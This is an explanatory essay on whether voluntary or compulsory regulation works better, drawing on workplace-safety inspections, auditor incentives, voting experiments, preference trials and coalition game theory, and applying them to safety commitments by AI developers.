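The second audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), found that 13 per cent of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates remain for up to six years, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. The auditors also checked a sample of reported injury rates, picked by judgement rather than at random, and found that 60 per cent were off by more than half, according to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*.

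OSHA accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and admitted some deficiencies, but maintained that it generally followed its own procedures. Its defence has some merit. If the injury figures are roughly right and only 12 or 13 per cent of members are worse than they should be, the programme has mostly admitted and kept the right sites. The others still matter, because they were excused from inspections that might have found their problems.

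OSHA didn't know whether membership makes a workplace safer. After an earlier audit, it had hired a consulting firm to find out, but GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* found the resulting study unreliable because of its design and low response rates.

### Workplace inspections by lottery

The evidence is better on the inspections that VPP members avoid, because California's workplace regulator chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. It is usually hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt. Those workplaces look dangerous compared with others, and their injury rates would probably fall after a bad year anyway.

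*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved employers and workers roughly $355,000 over about five years. They found no sign that the inspected companies lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

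Companies could not decline an inspection, so this comparison avoids the self-selection problem in the studies of 33/50 and Climate Challenge. The effect was still modest, as inspections prevented fewer than one in ten injuries.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel found much the same at the national level in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). They studied an OSHA programme for workplaces with high injury rates that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

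They also estimated that inspectors would have prevented more than twice as many injuries by going to the workplaces where, according to a statistical model, a visit was likely to prevent the most. A simpler rule, choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries, would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth roughly a billion dollars over a decade.

OSHA could do almost as well by inspecting the workplaces with the worst injury records (choosing on levels) as by inspecting those where inspections would prevent the most injuries (choosing on slopes). Unlike the organiser of a voluntary programme, a regulator can start with the worst performers, but it has to know who they are. OSHA knew because the law requires employers to record injuries. Regulators have no comparable record for AI developers.

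### Who picks the auditor

Requiring companies to take part doesn't help much if they can buy a good report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private firm audit their pollution every year. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the readings to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

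Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent readings showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

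Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody can say how much of this came from the lottery and how much from the fee or the repeat readings. But both groups of plants faced the same pollution limits and audit requirement. The groups differed in how their auditors got work and were paid.

If each company picks and pays its own outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the ones in Gujarat. Assigning auditors by lottery from an approved pool would remove much of that incentive, and companies could agree to this within a voluntary scheme.

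### How far the comparison goes

None of the studies made a single set of rules optional for some companies and compulsory for others, so they don't quite show that assignment works and volunteering doesn't. The California trial compared inspected workplaces with workplaces under the same safety law that happened not to get a visit. Its 9.4 per cent figure therefore measures what a visit adds to the law, and leaves out whatever the law and the fear of a visit achieve at all workplaces.

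The programmes also differed in what they required and how they enforced it. Safety inspectors look for specific hazards and can order repairs and impose fines. Responsible Care set out management practices and relied on embarrassment to enforce them. It might have achieved a good deal more while remaining optional if the chemical industry had sent in outside inspectors and expelled the worst members, although some companies would presumably have left. Inspections in California might have achieved less if the inspectors had been unable to fine anyone.

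Some of the contrast also comes from differences in statistical precision. A lottery makes it possible to detect an effect of 9 per cent, but Vidovic and Khanna's estimates for the 33/50 plants vary too widely to detect an effect of that size. The evaluations of the three pollution programmes also don't give a cost to compare with the $355,000 saved by an inspection. A programme that only sends out letters and certificates might be worth running even if it achieves very little.

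So the evidence against weak enforcement is stronger than the evidence against voluntary participation. All four voluntary programmes let members miss their commitments with few or no consequences, and most AI commitments have the same weakness.

### Standards that outlast the programme

Supporters of voluntary programmes could answer that emissions in the first few years are the wrong measure. Companies that meet to write a code learn from one another, and the code can spread to companies and governments that had no part in writing it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count 45 countries whose chemical industries had adopted a version of Responsible Care by 2000, and other industries, such as electricity, had copied it.

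King and Lenox's results give this some support. The chemical industry's total toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and companies outside the programme improved faster after it began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect. But the public register of emissions could also explain the improvement, and King and Lenox's data cannot separate the two effects.

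Responsible Care also got stricter. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the criticism, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that according to a federal report his work with Lenox had directly helped to reform Responsible Care. He has an obvious interest in that account. Still, the voluntary code became more like a binding one after researchers had used data from compulsory reporting to show that the original wasn't working.

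The best evidence for voluntary programmes probably comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to research cited by King and Lenox, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It could pass its findings to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and did so twice. In one of those cases, the commission inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

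Like frontier AI, the nuclear industry had few companies. But unlike AI developers, nuclear operators faced limited competition because of regulation, so one that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

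## Does choosing to join change how a participant behaves?

American nuclear operators inspected one another through an institute they had set up themselves. They may have cooperated with it only because another accident would have harmed them so much, in which case a government inspectorate could have got the same results. Or they may have cooperated partly because the institute was their own.

Participants who volunteer can outperform those who are assigned for two reasons. They may have been different to begin with, which is a selection effect. Deciding to take part may also change how they behave, for example by strengthening their sense of obligation or their trust that others will keep to the rules.

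The difference matters for predicting what a law would do. Let *r* be the amount by which a company would cut harm if a regulator imposed the rules, and *c* any extra cut it makes because it chose them. A study of volunteers measures *r* + *c*, however carefully it corrects for selection, but a law would produce only *r*. In the example of ten developers, the optional regime did best when the four middling and two careless developers joined and cut harm by 20 units. If a quarter of that cut came from having chosen, those six would cut only 15 units under compulsion, and the four careful developers would add 2. Universal assignment would then remove 17 units of harm at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 7 instead of 12, while the optional regime would still gain 14.

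Fowlie and colleagues assumed that *c* was zero in Sacramento. *Choosing Who Chooses* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2022), a study of electricity rebates in Japan, made the same assumption for part of its analysis. The assumption is hard to test because the people who choose a rule are usually the ones who like it.

### A vote that a computer could override

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem with a game played by 276 Brown University students in groups of four. In each round, a computer paired students within their group, and each student chose to cooperate or defect. After ten rounds, they voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, though the instructions never called it a fine.

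| You | The other player | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defects | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a player always earns more by defecting. The fine makes cooperating the better choice only for a player who is at least about 94 per cent sure that the other will cooperate too, so it works only if the players trust each other.

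In 38 of the 69 groups, the computer followed the majority and broke any ties. In the other 31, it ignored the vote and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their group's vote had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many had voted for it. They then played ten more rounds.

In the first of those rounds, 72 per cent of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50 per cent in groups that had it imposed. This comparison mixes the effect of choosing with selection, because about three quarters of the students in the groups that chose the fine supported it, compared with only half in the other groups. But the researchers recorded every vote, including those the computer ignored, so they could compare students who had voted the same way.

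| Share who cooperated | Fine, chosen | Fine, imposed | No fine, chosen | No fine, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Choosing the fine by vote raised cooperation by 24 percentage points among students who had voted for it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It made no difference at first among students who had voted against it.

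If the groups with an imposed fine had contained as many supporters as the groups that chose it, about 54 per cent of them would have cooperated. Selection therefore explains about 4 points of the 22-point gap between chosen and imposed fines, and choosing explains the other 18. Dal Bó and colleagues use a broader comparison, between groups that voted the fine in and groups that voted it down. Cooperation differed by 55 points between these groups. They attribute 8 per cent of that to selection, 66 per cent to the fine itself and 26 per cent to having chosen it. (Their own cooperation rates imply 64 and 28 per cent for the last two, which hardly matters.)

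The effect on supporters stayed between 20 and 32 points through all ten rounds, though it was statistically borderline in many of them. From the third round to the sixth, opponents of the fine also cooperated about 30 points more when their group had chosen it, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. After the sixth round, the difference among opponents was no longer detectable.

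Players also learn from a successful vote that at least half the group wanted the fine, which could make them more willing to trust one another. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 148 other students and told them whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Of the supporters who had this information but had the fine imposed on them, 62.5 per cent cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. The information seems to account for about a fifth of the effect, and possibly none of it.

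The main result comes from only 88 students who voted for the fine and then played with it. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared whole groups whose votes had split two to two, cooperation over the ten rounds was 52 per cent with a chosen fine and 44 per cent with an imposed one. With only eleven such groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Later experiments with votes

Two of the same researchers later looked for the effect with a simpler method that doesn't require knowing how people would have voted on a rule imposed on them. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, found it again in the Brown data but not in a new experiment. The first result checks the original analysis but doesn't replicate it. The new experiment paid people for doing a task, and nobody's pay depended on how hard the others worked, according to an earlier version of the paper (Dal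 Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019, *The Democracy Effect*). So choosing a rule may matter mostly when people depend on one another's behaviour, as they did in the Brown game. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on one null result and the two experiments differed in other ways.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace*, studied a setting more like a company. They put participants into teams of three that shared the revenue from a joint task, so each member was tempted to let the others do the work. Some teams chose to reduce their members' private benefits for the good of the group. Making that choice themselves also raised their output per unit of working time.

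There is some evidence that compulsion reduces goodwill. Redistributing earnings usually weakens people's incentive to work. In *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran (2019) found that this effect was substantially smaller when people had voted for the redistribution than when the experimenters imposed it. They suggest that a vote makes redistribution seem more legitimate. The goodwill may carry over to other rules. In *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, people who had successfully voted for one policy sometimes cooperated more under a later policy they had no say in.

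Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the laboratory results, but selection could explain it. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often if they had written the rules themselves, and other work linking employees' participation in decisions to higher productivity. Villages that write their own rules may have been more cooperative already, and well-run companies may be more likely to consult their staff.

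Voting also differs somewhat from opting in. At Brown, a student who voted against the fine was still subject to it if the majority voted for it, whereas a developer that dislikes a voluntary commitment can stay out. The experiment more closely resembles an industry association adopting a rule for all its members. If the results applied there, outvoted members would at first behave as they would under a law, and might then improve for a while because the others did.

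### Letting patients choose their treatment

Medical researchers have studied individual choice more directly. They worry that patients who get a treatment they didn't want will try less hard or drop out, which would make an ordinary randomised trial misleading. One way to investigate this is a *doubly randomised preference trial*. Researchers randomly select some patients to choose their own treatment, then randomly assign treatments to the rest.

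Suppose 60 per cent of the patients with a choice pick talking therapy, and they improve by an average of 10 points. Patients assigned to therapy by lottery improve by an average of 8.8. Because the first lottery made the two groups alike, about 60 per cent of the assigned patients would also have picked therapy. If those patients improved by 10 points too, the other 40 per cent must have improved by only 7, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. Researchers can therefore estimate how people do on a treatment they didn't want, without asking anyone in the assigned group what they wanted.

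That calculation assumes that choosing has no effect of its own. If it does have one, patients who wanted therapy and got it by luck might improve by less than 10 points. The trial can show whether offering a choice helps, but not whether the benefit comes from a better match between patient and treatment or from the act of choosing. The Brown experiment could isolate the effect of choosing because the researchers recorded what everyone wanted before the computer intervened.

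One of the larger trials, Women Take PRIDE, offered women aged 60 and over a programme for managing heart disease, either in six weekly small-group meetings or by working through the same material alone. A first lottery decided which women could choose between the two formats. Chahine and Aban (2024), in *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant’s treatment choice*, explain that this lottery took place before anyone contacted the women, and that neither group knew about the other. Women without a choice therefore had no reason to feel that they had missed out.

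In *The effect of patient choice of intervention on health outcomes*, Clark, Janz and colleagues (2008) studied 1,075 women who either chose between group meetings and working alone or were assigned one of these formats. The women who chose had better psychological and social wellbeing after four months, but more heart symptoms after eighteen months. This is likely because most women with a choice seem to have picked the group meetings. Among women who preferred the meetings, those who got them felt better at four months, but those randomly assigned to work alone had fewer symptoms at eighteen months.

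Even a trial of this size may be too small to detect an effect of choice. Chahine and Aban found no sign that choice changed either format's effect on how far the women could walk in six minutes. But they had usable measurements for only 443 women, and they calculated that they would need at least 2,500 to detect an effect of the size they observed.

Choice has a clearer effect on whether patients stay in treatment. Chen and Wang (2023), in *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, combined six doubly randomised trials in mental health. About 18 per cent of patients with a choice dropped out, compared with 29 per cent of those without one. The benefit of getting the preferred treatment ranged from 0.04 to 0.57 standard deviations. In a trial of training for parents, it was 0.07 on one measure of parenting and 0.57 on another.

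*The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) covered more studies and found that choice reduced depression by 0.17 standard deviations. This small effect would put the average patient with a choice ahead of about 57 per cent of those without one. But the figure also includes trials that asked patients what they wanted and then assigned treatments regardless. Some of those patients may have done worse because they were disappointed, which would exaggerate the benefit of choice. Of the doubly randomised trials, three out of seven found a benefit for depression, and none of the three that measured anxiety found a benefit for it.

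All these patients had already agreed to treatment and were choosing between two kinds. The closest equivalent in AI is the choice the European Union's AI Act gives providers about how to comply. The medical trials suggest that such a choice might make providers less likely to give up on the rules. But the heart programme suggests that providers might choose the method most comfortable for them over the one that works best.

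### From students and patients to companies

Any sense of obligation within a company is felt by the people who work there. When a chief executive signs a safety commitment, the engineers who have to carry it out have usually not voted on it, and to them it may feel no more voluntary than a law. If the results from Kamei and Tabero's teams apply, a developer might gain more from letting its staff help write the internal rules than from signing the commitment. A sense of obligation that depends on having taken part in a decision may also disappear when management changes.

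Companies may also calculate more carefully than students do. At Brown, the effect of choosing appeared only among supporters of the fine whose maths scores were in the lower half. In that half, 86 per cent cooperated when the fine was chosen and 37.5 per cent when it was imposed, compared with 77 and 76 per cent in the upper half. This is not a strong reason to doubt that choosing matters to a company with lawyers and strategists, because only 33 supporters faced an imposed fine, leaving very few in each half. When supporters were divided by their scores on a different test of strategic reasoning, the effect was about the same in both halves.

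On the other hand, AI developers depend on one another's behaviour, like the players in the Brown game and unlike the workers in the later experiment that found no effect. A developer that delays a model for testing loses less if its rivals delay theirs too. Signing together could therefore help by making each company more confident that the others will keep the commitment.

The 73 hospitals that stayed in Medicare's payment programme were first required to take part and later chose to, so they offer one way to look for an effect of choosing in real organisations. If choosing mattered, their savings should have grown after they opted in. But Medicare also lowered its prices between the two periods, which gave the hospitals another reason to save.

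At Brown, an imposed fine raised cooperation by about 70 per cent as much as a chosen one, for the same mix of voters. As a rough estimate, if developers responded like the students, forcing companies to follow a set of rules would achieve nearly a third less than if the same companies had volunteered. But the chosen and imposed rules at Brown carried the same fine, and most AI commitments carry no penalty. Among students who had voted for a fine, only 24 per cent cooperated when there was none, whether or not their vote had counted, compared with 58 per cent when a fine was imposed. A law with penalties could therefore achieve more than a pledge without them, even if choosing mattered as much to developers as it did to the students.

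## Can developers who stay out undo the gains?

AI developers affect one another much more than hospitals or households do. When one developer delays a model to test it, its rivals benefit from the lower risk and may also gain its customers. A developer that stays out while benefiting from the caution of those who joined is *free-riding*. Economists call it *leakage* when risky work moves from the developers that joined to those that didn't. Free-riding tends to keep a voluntary regime small, and leakage makes it achieve less than its size suggests.

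### Cartels that stop at three members

Price cartels have the same problem, although their cooperation is bad for customers. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models identical firms that sell one product. Some form a cartel, which sets the price and limits its own output to keep the price up. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so an outsider always earns more than a member.

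It doesn't follow that every member leaves. In a small industry, one departure lowers the price noticeably, and the firm that left has to sell at the lower price. Write *M*(*k*) for a member's profit when the cartel has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) for an outsider's. The cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining:

*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) and *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1).

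D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one cartel size meets both conditions if the number of firms is finite. That size can be very small. In their worked example, only a cartel of three is stable, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

The example also shows leakage. With ten firms, the formulas imply that the three members together produce about 0.20 units less than they would under competition, while the seven outsiders produce about 0.08 more. The outsiders therefore cancel about 41 per cent of the cut. This should benefit customers when the firms are cutting output, but it would be bad for them if the firms were cutting risk.

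### A safety pact among ten firms

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this kind of reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten identical firms each decide whether to be cautious. A cautious firm loses 5, but its caution gives each of the ten firms, including itself, a benefit of 2. A firm acting alone would lose 5 to gain 2, so it isn't cautious, even though its caution would bring the group 20 in total benefits. Suppose firms can form a pact whose members are cautious whenever that leaves them better off than if none of them were.

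| Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (if they were cautious) | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | none left out | 150 |

Two members would each lose 1 by being cautious, so a pact of two does nothing. In a pact of three, each member gains 1. If one left, the other two would stop being cautious and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 1, so all three stay.

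A fourth member has no such reason to stay. It gains 3 inside the pact, but if it leaves, it gains 6, because the other three still gain 1 each and will carry on. The same is true in any larger pact, where a firm that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2. So the pact settles at three members and a total gain of 45, compared with 150 if everyone joined.

The stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5, so the stable size is 3. Oddly, a larger benefit can make the stable size smaller, as the next table shows by keeping the cost at 5 and changing the benefit.

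| Benefit to each firm from one firm's caution | Stable members | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 21 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 150 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 250 | 20% |

Nearly all developers join the pact when there is almost nothing to gain, but very few join when there is a lot. High take-up alone therefore doesn't show that the pact achieves much. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied a similar game and found that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with three countries or succeed with 200.

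There are fewer firms at the frontier of AI than in the example, which helps a little. With six firms and the original cost and benefit, three would still join, but they would achieve half of the possible gain (21 out of 42).

### Ways for a pact to grow

The example assumes that the cost and benefit of a firm's caution don't depend on how many other firms are cautious. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from examples that, like this one, use particular formulas for costs and benefits, so the answer can change with the formula.

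Fixed costs can hold a larger group together, as *Formation of International Environmental Agreements* argues for pacts to cut emissions. Suppose ten AI developers share a testing programme that costs 8 in total, and caution costs each of them 1 on top of its share. With ten members, each pays 1.80. A member that left would save 1.80 but lose a benefit of 2, so it stays. With only five members, each pays 2.60, so leaving is profitable. Such a pact could remain universal once it had enough members, but it would have trouble reaching that size.

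Foresight can also help keep a pact together. The usual definition of stability assumes that a firm considers only its own departure. In the original example, each member of a six-firm pact gains 7. If one left, two of the remaining five would then want to leave as well. The first firm to leave would end up with 6, the gain of an outsider to a pact of three, so it does better to stay. Likewise, a pact of nine holds because one departure would lead to two others and leave six members. A pact of ten still fails, because the other nine would stay if one firm left, and that firm would gain 18. This is more encouraging, but it requires every firm to predict correctly what the others will do.

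Leakage works in the opposite direction. Suppose the three members' caution is worth 6 to each firm, but outsiders take on some of the risky work the members stopped doing. If that cancels more than a sixth of the benefit, each member gets less than the 5 it gave up, and the pact collapses. The pact would still be worthwhile for the ten firms together until leakage reached three quarters. Outsiders can therefore end a voluntary regime without undoing most of its gains.

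AI developers that slow down could lose customers, staff and investment to faster rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how much risk would move with them, so it isn't clear whether the industry is above or below the threshold of one sixth, or its equivalent for AI.

### All or nothing

A *minimum-participation clause* states that an agreement takes effect only if a certain number of parties join. In the ten-firm example, the pact could require all ten. Staying out would then reduce a firm's own gain from 15 to 0, so all ten would sign.

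A clause that cancels the pact unless all ten firms sign works only if the firms believe the threat. Suppose nine have signed and the tenth refuses. The clause cancels the pact, but the nine could sign a new one without the clause and gain 13 each instead of nothing. If the tenth firm expects this, it will hold out and gain 18. A clause requiring three members is credible because two members would lose money by continuing, but with a higher minimum, the remaining members would have to give up a profit to carry out the threat.

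People might carry it out anyway, if they would rather have nothing than let someone else free-ride. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested this at the University of Amsterdam with groups of four who stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 points and could put some into a common pot. Each point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. A player who contributed alone therefore lost points, but the group gained.

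Before contributing, players announced whether they were willing to be bound. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to go ahead. If they all agreed, the computer put each member's 20 points into the pot, and the members split a cost of 2 points. Non-members could still choose how much to contribute, and got the same return from the pot. The table gives the points each player would earn if non-members contributed nothing. Without any contributions, everyone would have 20.

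| Return per point | Willing players | Points per member | Points per non-member | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | none left out | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | none left out | 91% |

Players usually refused agreements with three members at the lower return and two at the higher one, although anyone who cared only about their own points in that round should have accepted. Of the agreements that went ahead, 83 per cent at the lower return and 68 per cent at the higher one included all four players. Most players who were willing to join expected everyone else to join too, so these large groups probably did not result from failed attempts to form small ones.

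Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal outcomes. At the lower return, three willing players who refuse give up about 3 points each and deprive the free-rider of 24. But refusing may also have been strategic, because the same four people met again in the next round, and a player who had seen a pact fail might decide to join. The experiment doesn't separate these two motives.

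The threat to walk away was therefore more credible than the theory predicts, but players also had to carry it out. When somebody was willing to be bound, agreements still failed to take effect 57 per cent of the time at the lower return and 39 per cent at the higher one. Even so, the option to form an agreement raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be chance, and players whose agreement had failed contributed only 8.5 on average. A failed attempt may therefore be worse than no attempt at the higher return, though the evidence is borderline.

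If AI developers behaved like these players, they might reject a pact that left out a major rival, even if joining would make them better off. For American companies, that rival could be a Chinese developer, since few Chinese developers have signed the same commitments as the Americans. Kosfeld and colleagues recount that in 2001, after the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Australia's environment minister similarly doubted that the protocol could succeed without the Americans.

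In Amsterdam, the computer enforced every agreement perfectly. A safety pact that nobody can enforce would be harder to form, because members would have to worry about other members cheating as well as outsiders free-riding.

### Two teams in a race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, include teams that promise to be safe and then break the promise. They conclude that sanctions work better when applied only to teams that have made the promise, a result unusually favourable to opt-in participation.

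In the model, two teams race to build a very profitable AI system. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. A safe team pays a cost of 1 and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, which is 1.5 in most of the calculations. The teams also share an income of 4 per round, in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins 10,000, or the teams split it if they tie. A safe team takes about 100 rounds to finish.

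An unsafe winner has probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. A team's average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Own conduct | Rival's conduct | Payoff | If *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.6 | If *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 152.4(1 − *p*) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 77(1 − *p*) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

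When the risk is 0.2, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones because they finish sooner and usually avoid harm. At 0.6, both teams would do better if both were safe, but each can gain by being unsafe while the other is safe. At 0.9, a team with a safe rival has no reason to be unsafe.

The boundaries between these zones come almost entirely from the prize. Two safe teams each get 50 per round from it, and two unsafe teams each get 75(1 − *p*), so safety is better for the pair if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33. Han and colleagues assume that teams copy the more successful behavior. In a large population, safe behavior then tends to spread if it does better than unsafe behavior against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 50 > (150 + 75)(1 − *p*), or *p* above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is about 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, safety is better for the pair but conflicts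 with each team's private interest.

### Sanctions for everyone, or only for broken pledges

Han and colleagues then let teams make a pledge before the race. The pledge binds only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it can be slowed down as punishment. Teams choose among five strategies, listed here with descriptive names instead of the paper's abbreviations.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | If both have pledged | Otherwise |
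|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Quiet signer | Yes | Safe, but leaves punishment to others | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | No pledge applies | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | No pledge applies | Safe |

The punishment lowers a cheat's speed by 1. It also lowers the enforcer's speed, by 0.3 in one set of calculations and by 1 in another, which is enough to stop a safe team. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an outside institution punishes cheats, so there are no enforcers.

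For comparison, the researchers ran the model without pledges, punishing any unsafe team. They describe this as a regime in which nobody had a choice, so it corresponds to assigned participation. A hundred teams copied one another's strategies, with occasional random changes, and the researchers recorded how much of the time each strategy prevailed.

| Risk of disaster | Better for the two teams | Punishing all unsafe conduct | Punishing only broken pledges |
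|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Mostly safe over much of this range if punishment is cheap | Open risk-takers prevail |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Often unsafe over much of this range if punishment is costly | Enforcers prevail at first, then safe outsiders |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Safe outsiders prevail |

Costly punishment allowed some cheats to survive in the middle range. But at a risk of 0.6, unsafe conduct was still less common with pledges than without them for most strengths of punishment. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe conduct prevailed with or without pledges.

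The pledge works because signers don't have to be careful when their rival hasn't signed. A signer facing a rival that openly takes risks is unsafe too, and both earn 77(1 − *p*). The signer therefore loses nothing by signing, apart from a small fee in some versions. When two signers meet, each earns 51, which is more than 77(1 − *p*) once the risk exceeds about one third. So signing becomes worthwhile at almost the same risk level at which safety becomes better for the pair. A regulator that punished all unsafe conduct would have to know whether the race was in the low-risk zone, but the pledge works without any regulator knowing the risk.

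### Does the result survive outside the model?

The low-risk zone matters a great deal for this conclusion. Take an institution that slows every unsafe team from 1.5 to 0.5. Such a team would lose to any safe rival, so by the model's payoffs nobody would gain by being unsafe at any level of risk. In the middle zone, compulsory sanctions would then do at least as well as voluntary ones. Their only disadvantage would be that they prevent haste at low risk, which the model treats as a loss. (If skipping precautions made a team three times as fast, the same punishment would leave it at twice the speed of a safe team. Compulsory sanctions would then be too weak in part of the middle zone, and pledges could do better there as well.)

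In the model, haste is beneficial at low risk because a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. But safety rules for AI exist largely because other people could be hurt. When the chance of a disaster is 0.2, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, but this advantage disappears if a disaster would do everyone else harm worth more than about two thirds of the prize. For a system that could help someone build a weapon, that harm might be many times the prize. Haste would then be beneficial only at very small probabilities of disaster, which would weaken the main argument against sanctioning everyone.

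The pledge also has to be mutual. With two teams this is simple, because a signer takes precautions if the other team has signed and races if it hasn't. A real developer releases the same model into a market with several competitors, so it can't be careful towards those that signed while racing against one that didn't. If one company refuses to sign, the others must either let it get ahead or give up their own precautions, which brings back the ten-firm problem. Han and colleagues expect the broad results to hold with more teams, but leave pledges among more than two for later work. They do report that the high-risk zone, where teams act safely without intervention, disappears as the number of competitors grows.

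Finally, somebody has to notice a broken pledge and punish it severely. In the model, if a developer caught cheating loses the race, cheating on a safe partner stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds about one in six at a risk of 0.6, or about 45 per cent at a risk of 0.4. But losing the race is an enormous penalty. A fine worth 5 per round would deter nobody at either level of risk, even if every cheat were fined. Nobody has announced any penalty for breaking the White House accord of September 2026, so it looks very different from the pledges that succeed in the model.

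Han and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their proposal closer to law than to the usual voluntary code, because a team that signs accepts a real penalty for breaking its commitment. Their result supports letting companies choose whether to sign, but only if that penalty is enforced.

### Compulsory rules that leave someone out

A law can also leave out some of the companies that affect a product's safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, say for use in hospitals. The two companies share the revenue, and customers pay more for a safer product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's system, the finished product or both.

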